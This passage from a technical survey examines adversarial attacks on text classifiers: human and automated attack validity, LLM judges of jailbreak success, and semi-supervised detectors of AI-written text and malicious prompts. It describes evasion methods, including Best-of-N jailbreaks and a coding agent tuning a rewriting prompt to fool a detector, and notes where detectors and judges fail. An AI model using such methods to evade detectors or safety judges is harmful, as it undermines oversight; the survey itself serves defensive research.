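They then tightened TextFooler's limits until readers did agree, on average, that the meaning survived. The new version required much closer synonyms, kept each edited sentence more similar to the original, and ran a grammar checker on every edit. These changes cut the attack's success rate on five datasets from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because strict automatic limits also reject some good edits. Still, a success rate of 90% depends heavily on what the attack is allowed to do to the text.

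From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 attacks for training and the strict version only 825. Adding TextFooler's attacks to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on clean text, while adding the better attacks from the strict version slightly raised it. In this test, neither set significantly changed robustness. Morris and colleagues generated their attacks only once, so this result doesn't contradict the large gains that Ivgi and Berant got by generating attacks throughout training.

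A sentence's meaning can change without changing its label, so we can't tell from these ratings how many labels were wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked the labels directly. They ran a range of automatic attacks on five standard language tasks and filtered the results, first by program and then by hand. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark, AdvGLUE, only if at least four of them chose the original label.

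Between 50% and 70% of the attacks that people read failed the human check: 30% to 40% because the workers disagreed about the label, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different one. The paper's summary overstates the problem by describing around 90% of the attacks as either changing the meaning or misleading the annotators. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples before people read them, either because too many words had changed or because the attack didn't fool two other models, and the second reason has nothing to do with labels. Workers agreed about misspellings much more often than about synonym swaps.

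AdvGLUE also shows that bad labels can't fully explain why attacks succeed. Most of its examples had passed the human check, yet the best model tested averaged 61 points on the benchmark, compared with 93 on the ordinary versions of the tasks. The benchmark favours attacks that fooled several models, so it is harder than a random sample of valid attacks would be.

Asthana and colleagues paid crowd workers to check 5,581 of their 1.5 million attacks. Five workers scored each text from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity, and the label survived if the median fell on the correct side of 3. Overall, 67.6% of labels survived. For abusive comments it was about 81%, and for sentiment only about half. An abusive comment often contains several insults, so changing one word may leave it abusive, whereas a single word can decide whether a short review is positive. Here are the results for some of the attacks,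 on film-review phrases and on comments by Wikipedia editors:

| Attack | What it changes | Labels kept: film reviews | Labels kept: abusive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words, using a language model's suggestions | 31% | 79% |
| TextFooler | Words, using synonyms | 43% | 74% |
| DeepWordBug | Spelling | 58% | 84% |
| VIPER | Letters, using look-alikes | 54% | 87% |

The last row is suspicious because replacing letters with look-alikes can't turn a bad review into a good one, yet 46% of VIPER's labels on film reviews were lost. Perhaps the text became hard to read, or the phrase was so mild that workers gave it a 3, which counted as a lost label. Some of the original labels may also have been wrong. A control group of unedited texts would have settled this, but Asthana and colleagues don't report one. If careful workers would also confirm roughly 54% of the labels on unchanged phrases,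 then VIPER did no damage to the labels, and BAE reversed or blurred about a quarter of them rather than two thirds.

The check cost about $3,200, or 57 cents per attack. At that price, checking the whole collection would have cost about $860,000. This expense is the main reason label inheritance is so common.

Later checks are no more reassuring. In a 2023 survey of 378 people, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, readers recognised 60.3% of word-based attacks as computer-altered, although a text can look odd and still have the right label. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its attack fooled classifiers more than 99% of the time, and an automatic measure scored it 0.84 out of 1 for preserving meaning on fact-checking texts. But when people judged a sample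 of its fact-checking attacks for a 2024 competition, they found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of the sample targeted a classifier that had already been adversarially trained. As in the formula above, a harder target may have left the attack with mostly invalid ways to succeed. The attack also took its replacements from a language model that fills in blanks, where an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

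Much of the newest work still uses small human checks or none. *LBA* (2026), which presents a low-query attack, had people assess 50 edited texts per attack and dataset. At that sample size, a measured rate of 80% could be off by 11 percentage points either way. *destroR* tests adversarial training in Bangla without having people check the labels, and warns that its automatic similarity measure can score very short texts as too similar. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) notes that researchers still mostly judge attacks by whether the model gets them wrong and pay little attention to what people perceive.

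### Attacks written by people

People can both write attacks and judge them, but they are slow. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of this approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They built a filter for a program that continues stories. The filter had to reject any new sentence in which a character was injured, even if the text only implied the injury.

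After training a classifier on fan fiction, they attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote texts that they believed described an injury but that the classifier considered safe. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. In the third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. Nobody relied on inherited labels. Human labellers read the new texts from every round and decided whether each contained an injury:

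| Source | Training texts | Share labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with machine-written endings | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attacks written with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors were supposed to submit only texts with an injury, so the 46% shows how often a human attacker and a human labeller can disagree. If each hand-written attack produced roughly the same number of paraphrases, more than half of the paraphrases of injurious texts had lost the injury. This was probably partly because the classifier threw out paraphrases in which the injury was still obvious. Giving each paraphrase the label of its original would have added many harmless sentences marked as violent to the training set.

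Attacks are harder to label than ordinary text, even for careful readers. Two people labelling the same text disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary story excerpts and 10.2% of attacks. A more trusted labeller had to settle the disagreements over attacks.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a successful attack on the classifier. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67. Training made no detectable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after.

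Time is also the best guide to cost, since Ziegler and colleagues didn't have the contractors' pay rates. At 26 minutes each, a thousand new attacks would take more than 430 hours, not including time to check the labels. Attacks also take longer to find as the classifier improves. The contractors' later attacks tended to be borderline cases, with implied injuries instead of open violence. The researchers could still find blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, so the doubled time partly reflects what the contractors knew to try.

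### Imitating human attacks

If human attacks are too expensive to collect in bulk, a program could learn to generate similar ones. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this on the ANLI dataset in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. People wrote the hypotheses in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model. The first model had trained only on ordinary examples, while later models had also trained on attacks from earlier rounds.

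The researchers trained a classifier on the 16,900 human attacks from round 1 and then added artificial ones. Two came from standard word-swap programs. The other two came from a language model that had learned to write a hypothesis in the style of the round 1 attackers, given a premise and the desired label. In its second version, a small extra classifier steered each word toward that label. The researchers also read 100 examples from three of the four sources to see how many had correct labels. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on human attacks:

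| Added to the round 1 attacks | Correct labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler word swaps | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack word swaps | Not given | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitations, steered | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Both kinds of imitation raised accuracy on the two later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Word swaps lowered it on rounds 1 and 2 and raised it by a point or two on round 3, but the results there are still below the 33% that random guessing would get. Training the imitator on ordinary examples instead of human attacks helped much less on the later rounds and lowered accuracy on round 1, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more text.

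Of the three sources checked, the unsteered imitations had the worst labels, only a little better than chance, yet they were far more useful than TextFooler's attacks. Sinha and colleagues don't explain why. The kind of error may matter more than the number of errors. With three classes, labels that are right 39% of the time still favour the correct answer if the errors split evenly between the other two. A word-swap program like TextFooler may repeat the same mistake, such as keeping the label "supports" after replacing a key word with its opposite, and a model can learn that mistake as a rule. The imitations may also cover the tricks people use, which could outweigh a great deal of label noise.

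The later rounds of attacks had already been collected, so nobody tried to break the improved classifiers, and people might have found new weaknesses quickly. The added training lowered accuracy on ordinary examples. On a second task, detecting hate speech, only the steered imitations improved results on later rounds, and the gain was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The imitator needed at least several hundred human attacks before it helped. Still, the ANLI result suggests that a modest collection of human attacks is more useful as a model for generating new attacks than as a source of sentences to edit.

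### When language models write and judge the attacks

Ziegler and colleagues tried to have a language model write their attacks but gave up. Training the model required rewarding it for fooling the classifier, and there was no automatic way to tell whether a text really contained an injury. They rewarded texts on which two classifiers disagreed, but often one classifier had raised a false alarm rather than the other missing an injury. The attacks also lacked variety. They saw a deeper problem too. If a language model could label attacks better than the best classifier, engineers could use it to build a better classifier, and they would then need a still better labeller to find that classifier's mistakes.

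The usual way around this is to use a better but slower judge. A large language model may be too expensive to run on every message but affordable for labelling a training set. Language models now also write many of the attacks, either as new prompts or as variants of a newly reported jailbreak, and automated judges have become the standard way to decide which attacks worked. *LBA* cites recent studies in which GPT-4o's assessments of edited texts agreed well with people's.

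The evidence suggests that automated labels are much less reliable for jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four chat models under five kinds of attack. People scored each response from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the judges were right between 53% and 57% of the time on average, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

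Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. When three judges misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too, which suggests they share blind spots.

These figures don't mean that judges are useless on everything a chat model writes. The researchers only labelled responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But anyone who builds a training set from "successful" jailbreaks makes the same selection. By the paper's counts, people considered only about 22% of these flagged responses harmful. (The text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts and the distribution of scores point to 22%.)

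Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless responses is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. An attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with random changes to the spelling. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really were harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

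A judge's mistakes do less harm in adversarial training than one might expect from these numbers. The model should refuse a harmful request whether or not the attack worked, so when a judge wrongly marks an attack as successful, it only adds a weak attack with a correct label to the training data. Hu and colleagues found that training on weak attacks helps much less than training on effective ones, but still helps.

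The label becomes wrong when rewriting changes the request. If a language model softens a question about making a weapon until it asks about the history of weapons, the inherited label "refuse" trains the chat model to refuse a harmless question. A judge that only checks the response for harm won't catch this, because it doesn't check what the rewritten prompt asks for. Detectors of malicious prompts have the same weakness, since a paraphrase can drop the hidden instruction and keep the label "attack". Someone has to compare the rewritten prompt with the original, and the human checks of edited reviews suggest that automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute.

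## Can unlabelled text stand in for labelled attacks?

Labels are the expensive part of labelled attack data, and they are often unreliable. Unlabelled text costs almost nothing, so researchers have tried to train robust models on it. They have some reason to expect this to work, because much of robustness is giving the same answer before and after an edit, which they can check without knowing the right answer.

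### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error exactly in two. If a classifier fails on an input under attack, either it was already wrong about the clean input, or it was right and some permitted change made it wrong:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error on clean inputs. $R_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when clean but wrong under attack. For the classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs, the ordinary error was 13% and the boundary error 41%, which add up to a robust error of 54%.

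The boundary error still depends on labels, because it counts only inputs that the classifier got right. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used a slightly looser split that removes this dependence. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction on a clean input with label $y$, and $f(x')$ the prediction after a permitted change. If $f(x')\neq y$, then either $f(x)\neq y$ or $f(x')\neq f(x)$, since otherwise all three would be equal. Applying this to the worst change for each input and averaging gives

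$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \Pr[f(x)\neq y] \;+\; \Pr[f(x')\neq f(x)\ \text{for some permitted } x']$$

The last term measures instability and contains no label. The bound exceeds the true robust error only because it counts twice any input that is both misclassified and unstable, so the excess is at most the ordinary error.

A classifier that calls every review positive is perfectly stable but useless, so stability isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem in which such a classifier is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The most accurate classifier for that problem is never wrong on clean inputs but always wrong under attack. Some labels are therefore necessary to keep the first term low.

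The bound also assumes that the list of permitted changes is correct. If an edit on the list reverses a review's meaning, lowering the instability term repeats the mistake of label inheritance, and unlabelled text does not fix it.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues, who perturbed embeddings to improve ordinary accuracy, also tested a version that works on unlabelled text. It replaces the correct label with the model's own current output:

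1. Record the model's output probabilities for the text's joined embeddings, $s$.
2. Add a tiny random vector $d$ and measure how far the output moves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of this divergence at $s+d$ and set the perturbation to $r=\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$.
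4. Train the model to lower $\text{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s;\hat\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid s+r;\theta)\big]$, where $\hat\theta$ is a frozen copy of the parameters, so that its output at $s+r$ moves toward its earlier output at $s$.

The random vector is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, at $s$, so the gradient there is also zero. A short distance away, the gradient leans toward the direction in which the output is most sensitive. The search takes little computation. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) needed at most two forward and two backward passes through the network to approximate the gradient of the loss.

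The gains for text were in clean accuracy. The table shows error rates on clean test data for film reviews (IMDB), electronics reviews (Elec), news articles (RCV1) and short film-review snippets (Rotten Tomatoes):

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | No perturbation | Adversarial, with labels | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
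| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

Even here, the unlabelled text added little to the gains from labelled perturbations, and on Rotten Tomatoes it made results worse. The researchers suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled reviews overwhelmed the loss on a few thousand short labelled ones, so training favoured stability over correct answers. Combining the two losses reduced the error to 16.6%.

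They didn't attack the finished classifiers with altered text. Their closest test was a comparison of which words the model represents similarly. After training without perturbations, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", presumably because they appear in similar sentences. After virtual adversarial training, it was the twenty-first. This change might make the model less likely to misclassify text after some word swaps, but it isn't a measurement of robustness.

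Later work on text aimed at robustness directly. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) perturbs embeddings while a model is still learning general language from unlabelled text. This produced large gains on ANLI, the dataset of human-written attacks, and on two other datasets designed to be hard for language models. All three datasets were fixed, so they didn't test the new models against someone searching for their particular weaknesses. *SCAT* (2023) searches over real tokens without using labels. It makes two random variants of a sentence, uses gradients to substitute a few tokens in one of them, and trains the model to represent both variants and the attacked version similarly. An attacker could type these substitutions, unlike changes to embeddings, though some may change the sentence's meaning.

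### Robust self-training

Another approach is to guess the missing labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghavan and colleagues (2019) use a version they call robust self-training. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, use it to assign guessed labels, called pseudo-labels, to the rest, and then adversarially train a new classifier on all the examples.

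In the two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues, where robustness needs far more data than ordinary accuracy, all of the extra data can be unlabelled. Each input there is $x_i=y_i\theta^*+\sigma g_i$, a class pattern plus noise. Averaging $\tilde n$ inputs multiplied by their pseudo-labels $\tilde y_i$ gives the weights

$$\hat w = \Big(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta^* + \frac{\sigma}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i g_i$$

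The bracket is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If two thirds are correct, it equals one third. The noise term shrinks as the pool grows, so the weights end up pointing almost exactly along $\theta^*$. They are shorter than with perfect labels, but only their direction affects the classification. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example is enough for a robust error of 1%, provided the number of unlabelled examples grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, the same growth rate as for labelled examples.

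This result depends on the two classes being mirror images, so that a wrong label merely cancels part of the signal. Real classes aren't so tidy, but the method also worked on photographs. Carmon and colleagues tested it on the house-number dataset, where they could hide the true labels and later put them back:

| Training images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 86.0% |
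| 604,000 labelled | 86.4% |

Adding images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points, and adding their true labels raised it by only another 0.4. On small colour photographs, 500,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5%. Without adversarial training, self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy on clean photographs but 0% under attack.

Uesato and colleagues got similar results with fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled photographs, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled ones raised it to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% they got with true labels for all the photographs. Pseudo-labels seem to work better than stability alone. Carmon and colleagues adapted virtual adversarial training to the same task and found self-training 3 to 6 points more accurate.

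Both teams experimented only on images, and text has no clear equivalent of the house-number comparison. Someone could create one by hiding most of the labels in a review dataset, adversarially training a classifier on pseudo-labels, and attacking it with word swaps. I expect pseudo-labels to work fairly well for sentiment, since ordinary classifiers already label clean reviews accurately.

A more basic problem for detectors is that robust self-training teaches the new model to keep the first classifier's answers even when the text is reworded. If the first classifier labels a new kind of fraud as harmless, the new model learns to label it as harmless however the fraudster words it.

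### Learning from one labelled class

Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on an old detector to classify new attacks. It needs labelled examples of only one class, called the positive class, plus an unlabelled mixture of both classes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) applied it to detecting AI-written text, with human writing as the positive class and the text arriving at the detector as the mixture. Retraining a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use is a form of test-time adaptation.

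The argument is short. Let $H$ be the distribution of human text, $A$ that of familiar AI text and $B$ that of AI text rewritten to evade detection. The incoming mixture is

$$U=\lambda_H H+\lambda_A A+\lambda_B B$$

where each $\lambda$ is the unknown share of that kind of text. Let $S$ be the set of texts that a classifier accepts as human, and $H(S)$ the share of human text that falls in it. Now choose the classifier that accepts as little incoming text as possible while still accepting all human text, so that $H(S)=1$. The share of incoming text it accepts is

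$$U(S)=\lambda_H+\lambda_A A(S)+\lambda_B B(S)\;\ge\;\lambda_H$$

If some available classifier separates human from AI text perfectly, the minimum is exactly $\lambda_H$, and a classifier reaches it only when $A(S)=B(S)=0$. Such a classifier rejects all the AI text, including the rewritten kind, even though none of it is labelled.

The most obvious assumption is that human and AI text can be told apart. If their distributions overlap, no method can separate them fully, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) can't exceed $(1+\text{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. At a distance of 0.5, the ceiling is 75%. Ren and colleagues' detectors separated the two almost perfectly, even on single sentences, when trained on the right kind of text. That may change as AI writing improves.

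The labelled human text must also be representative of incoming human text. Otherwise the detector will learn to reject unfamiliar human writing along with AI writing.

The proof also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a flexible network could memorise the labelled human texts and reject everything else. It can learn something useful only if the rewritten texts resemble one another and enough of them arrive together. Ren and colleagues expect this to hold because many people use the same few language models and rewriting tools. The detector cannot learn from an attack that appears only once and in its own style.

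In practice they used a method from Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the labelled human texts from the incoming ones.
2. Estimate the human share of the incoming texts, $\alpha$. If 20% of the labelled human texts score above some high threshold and 5% of the incoming texts do, the estimate is $5/20=25\%$. This is correct if only human texts score that high.
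3. Set aside that share of the incoming texts, choosing those with the most human-like scores, and treat the rest as AI-written in the next round of training.

Step 2 needs its assumption about high scores because the mixture alone doesn't determine $\alpha$. If some AI text is indistinguishable from human text, the same incoming data could also come from a mixture with a smaller human share.

### How well the adaptive detector worked

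Ren and colleagues tested this on abstracts of scientific papers from 2020 and had a language model write its own version of each. To attack a detector, they gave the coding agent Claude Code the detector's scores on 15 AI-written abstracts and had the agent revise a rewriting prompt until most of the rewrites passed as human.

The commercial detector Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27.0% of those rewritten to evade it. The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the rewritten text, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The rewriting prompt targeted Pangram, and the adaptive detector had trained on unlabelled text from the same prompt. Pangram is also a general detector and classified whole abstracts, while the adaptive detector specialised in this material and classified single sentences. Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% implies that it classified essentially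 every human abstract correctly, so it was also less prone to flagging human text as AI.

A fairer comparison is with the team's supervised detector, which had the same underlying network as the adaptive one. After three rounds of attack and retraining, the supervised detector caught 49.2% of the newest AI text, while the adaptive detector caught 99%. Their balanced accuracies, 69.3% and 94.4%, imply that each wrongly flagged about a tenth of the human sentences. The adaptation therefore accounts for the improvement, which didn't come from flagging more human text.

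The test still favoured the adaptive detector, because the attacker worked against a frozen copy and the researchers then retrained the detector on unlabelled output from the new prompt before testing it. Without that retraining, the attack succeeded against this detector too. The researchers suggest that a constantly changing detector would be harder to attack than their frozen copy. That may be true, but they didn't test an attacker who plans for the retraining, for example by varying the style of each text. They also acknowledge that an attacker might poison the incoming data.

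On RAID, a public benchmark of AI-written text with fixed edits, adaptation helped much less. The supervised detector trained on unedited text, and the adaptive one trained on an unlabelled pool that included the edited kind:

| Edit | AI text caught, supervised | AI text caught, adaptive | Human text accepted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 98% | 98% | 77% |
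| Misspellings | 98% | 95% | 85% |
| Synonyms | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| Invisible spaces | 99% | 93% | 83% |

The supervised detector accepted 75% of human text throughout. Only look-alike letters gave it serious trouble, with results ranging from 10% to 100% between training runs. For the other edits in the table, adaptation mostly reduced false accusations but missed a few more AI texts. Adaptation was more useful when the AI text came from an unfamiliar model. A supervised detector trained on text from one chat model caught 41% of the text from another language model, while the adaptive detector caught 97%.

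On RAID, the adaptive detector also struggled to recognise human writing when the labelled human text was unrepresentative. In tests that moved from one kind of writing to another, the human texts in its unlabelled pool still came from the old kind. When the move was from scientific abstracts to news, it caught essentially all the AI text but accepted only 14% of the human news articles as human. The supervised detector accepted 13%. Ren and colleagues point to the scarcity of human text relative to AI text in this data, but the mismatch in human writing probably contributed.

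If human writing is what changes, the classes can be swapped so that known AI text is the positive class. A supervised detector trained on abstracts from 2010 accepted 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020. The adaptive detector, which uses the swap, accepted 90.2% and 89.8%, but it was worse at catching AI text.

### When few of the incoming texts are attacks

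In the main experiments, AI text made up half or three quarters of the unlabelled pool. Ren and colleagues also varied the amount of AI text used with 5,000 human sentences and found that small amounts were enough to beat the supervised detector. But for the tests with the fewest AI sentences, they reported only the share of AI text caught, not the false alarm rate, which is the main worry when attacks are rare.

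Pseudo-labels become less reliable when attacks are rare in the unlabelled pool. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. If half of the pool is attacks, 98% of the texts it labels "attack" really are attacks. If only 1% of the pool is attacks, that share falls to 31%, so most of the "attack" examples used to retrain a model are harmless texts. The image experiments avoided this problem because their classes were balanced. For the colour photographs, Carmon and colleagues selected the same number of unlabelled images for each class.

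Positive-unlabelled learning has a similar difficulty with its estimate of the class shares. Garg and colleagues proved that, with high probability and up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the error in this estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_p}}\right)$$

where $n_u$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled texts, and $q$ is the share of labelled texts above the best threshold. Nothing in this bound gets smaller when attacks are rare, so an error that hardly matters for a share of 75% can swamp a share of 1%.

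Suppose harmless text is the labelled class, each set has 10,000 texts, and a fifth of the harmless texts are above the threshold. If attacks make up 75% of the pool, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.2 percentage points. If they make up 1%, it is about 2.8 points, nearly three times the true share. An estimate of 4% would be unsurprising, and step 3 would then mark 400 texts as attacks when only 100 are. If the estimate were zero, step 3 would mark none, and the detector would learn nothing. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 1.3 million texts in each set, although a detector that separates the classes better could use a lower threshold and need fewer.

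Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, train a detector of malicious prompts for models that read both images and text, using unlabelled pools in which 0.1% to 10% of the prompts are attacks. When attacks are rare, the average of the model's internal representations is close to the representation of a typical harmless prompt, so attacks should be unusually far from it. The researchers find the directions in which the representations vary most and score each prompt by its distance from the average along those directions. They then label the highest scorers as attacks and use these labels to train a classifier. The classifier beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 5.39% on AUROC, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

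This can work only if attacks are distinctive enough to affect those directions. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts are attacks and the two class averages lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, this adds $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between them. At 10% attacks that is $0.09\,\Delta^2$, and at 0.1% it is about ninety times smaller, so ordinary differences in length or phrasing can dominate. Fang and colleagues saw a version of this when they translated harmless prompts into another language and back, and the prompts' scores became more like those of attacks. The classifier trained on the scores separated these reworded prompts from attacks more clearly than the scores did, but an attack that imitates ordinary prompts closely enough would still fall on the harmless side of the split the classifier learns from.

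## What happens when one class is rare in the training data?

Rare attacks are a problem even when every training example is labelled correctly. A classifier trained on imbalanced data is biased toward the common class, and adversarial training can increase that bias.

### Why the rare class can lose

Suppose each input is a single number $x$. Inputs from the common class are normally distributed around $+2$ and those from the rare class around $-2$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The common class is nine times as frequent as the rare one. The classifier assigns every input above a threshold $t$ to the common class.

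Moving the threshold to the left gets more common inputs right and more rare inputs wrong. The best threshold is the point where these effects cancel:

$$0.9\,e^{-(t-2)^2/2}=0.1\,e^{-(t+2)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives $4t=-\ln 9$, so $t=-0.55$. Ordinary training moves the threshold 0.55 from the midpoint toward the rare class.

If an attacker can move any input by up to 1, the worst attack moves common inputs left and rare inputs right, so the classes behave as if their centres were $+1$ and $-1$. The same calculation gives $2t=-\ln 9$, so $t=-1.10$. The attack halves the distance between the classes, so each value of $x$ is weaker evidence about its class. The odds are still nine to one, so an input has to lie twice as far from zero on the rare side to outweigh them.

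| Training | Threshold | Rare class, clean | Rare class, attacked | Common class, attacked | Overall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.55 | 92.7% | 67.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial | −1.10 | 81.6% | 46.1% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial, classes weighted equally | 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Out of 1,000 attacked inputs, a classifier with adversarial training gets about 38 more common ones right and 21 more rare ones wrong. Overall robust accuracy therefore rises while accuracy on the rare class falls. The model in the last row treats both classes equally, but its overall score is lower than the 90% that a classifier would get by labelling every input as common. Choosing by overall score alone would therefore lead to the wrong model for protecting the rare class.

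Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, proved a more general version. Each input has $n$ independent features centred on $\pm\eta$, the common class is $r$ times as frequent, and the attacker can move every feature by $\varepsilon<\eta$. After adversarial training, the robust error of the rare class is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

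where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For ordinary training, the last denominator contains $\eta$ in place of $\eta-\varepsilon$. That makes the error smaller, so in this model adversarial training always hurts the rare class under attack.

Imbalance matters most when an attack nearly closes the gap between the classes. With ten features instead of one, the rare class's robust error in the example would rise only from 0.14% to 0.24%, because the classes remain far apart even under attack. With one feature and an attack of size 1.5, its robust accuracy would fall from 48% to under 5%.

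The theorem also assumes that the attacker alters examples from both classes. Spammers disguise spam as ordinary mail, but they have little reason to disguise ordinary mail as spam. If the attacker shifts only the rare class in the one-dimensional example, the centres become $+2$ and $-1$, and the best threshold is $-0.23$. The rare class's robust accuracy is then 78%, compared with 67% after ordinary training. Adversarial training that disguises only the attacks can therefore improve a detector's robust accuracy on rare attacks.

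### What happens on images

The most detailed experiments on this problem use images, so their numbers don't apply directly to text. Researchers take a balanced collection of small photographs and discard training images until the class sizes decrease steadily, which gives a "long-tailed" dataset. They keep the test set balanced. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a ratio of 50 leaves 5,000 training images in the largest class and 100 in the smallest. On CIFAR-100, a ratio of 10 leaves 500 in the largest class and 50 in the smallest.

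Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) were the first to study adversarial training in this setting, in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*. Compared with training on the full balanced dataset, training on the long-tailed one made the common classes more robust and the rare classes less robust. To check whether a shortage of images explained this, they also trained on a balanced dataset with as many images as the long-tailed one. Robustness then fell fairly evenly across the classes, so the uneven results came from the imbalance.

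The rarest class can lose almost all its protection. At an imbalance ratio of 50, Cho and colleagues measured 29.3% robust accuracy overall after standard adversarial training, but 1.0% on the rarest class. Using an attack a quarter of the usual size, they also found that an ordinary model could be more robust than an adversarially trained one on rare classes, as the theorem predicts. At the usual size, Wu and colleagues found that strong attacks reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to zero, so adversarial training could not lower it further.

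### Correcting for class frequency

Wu and colleagues found that showing the model images from rare classes more often lowered robust accuracy from 28.2% to 24.3%. Repeating the same few images adds no variety and makes them easier to memorise. Giving these images more weight in the loss raised robust accuracy slightly, from 28.2% to 29.0%.

A better correction changes the loss itself:

$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

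Here $z_j$ is the model's score for class $j$, $n_j$ is the number of training examples in that class, and $y$ is the correct class. During training, the factors $n_j$ account for how common each class is, so the scores don't have to. After training, the model compares the scores without these factors. In the one-dimensional example, this would move the threshold back to 0.

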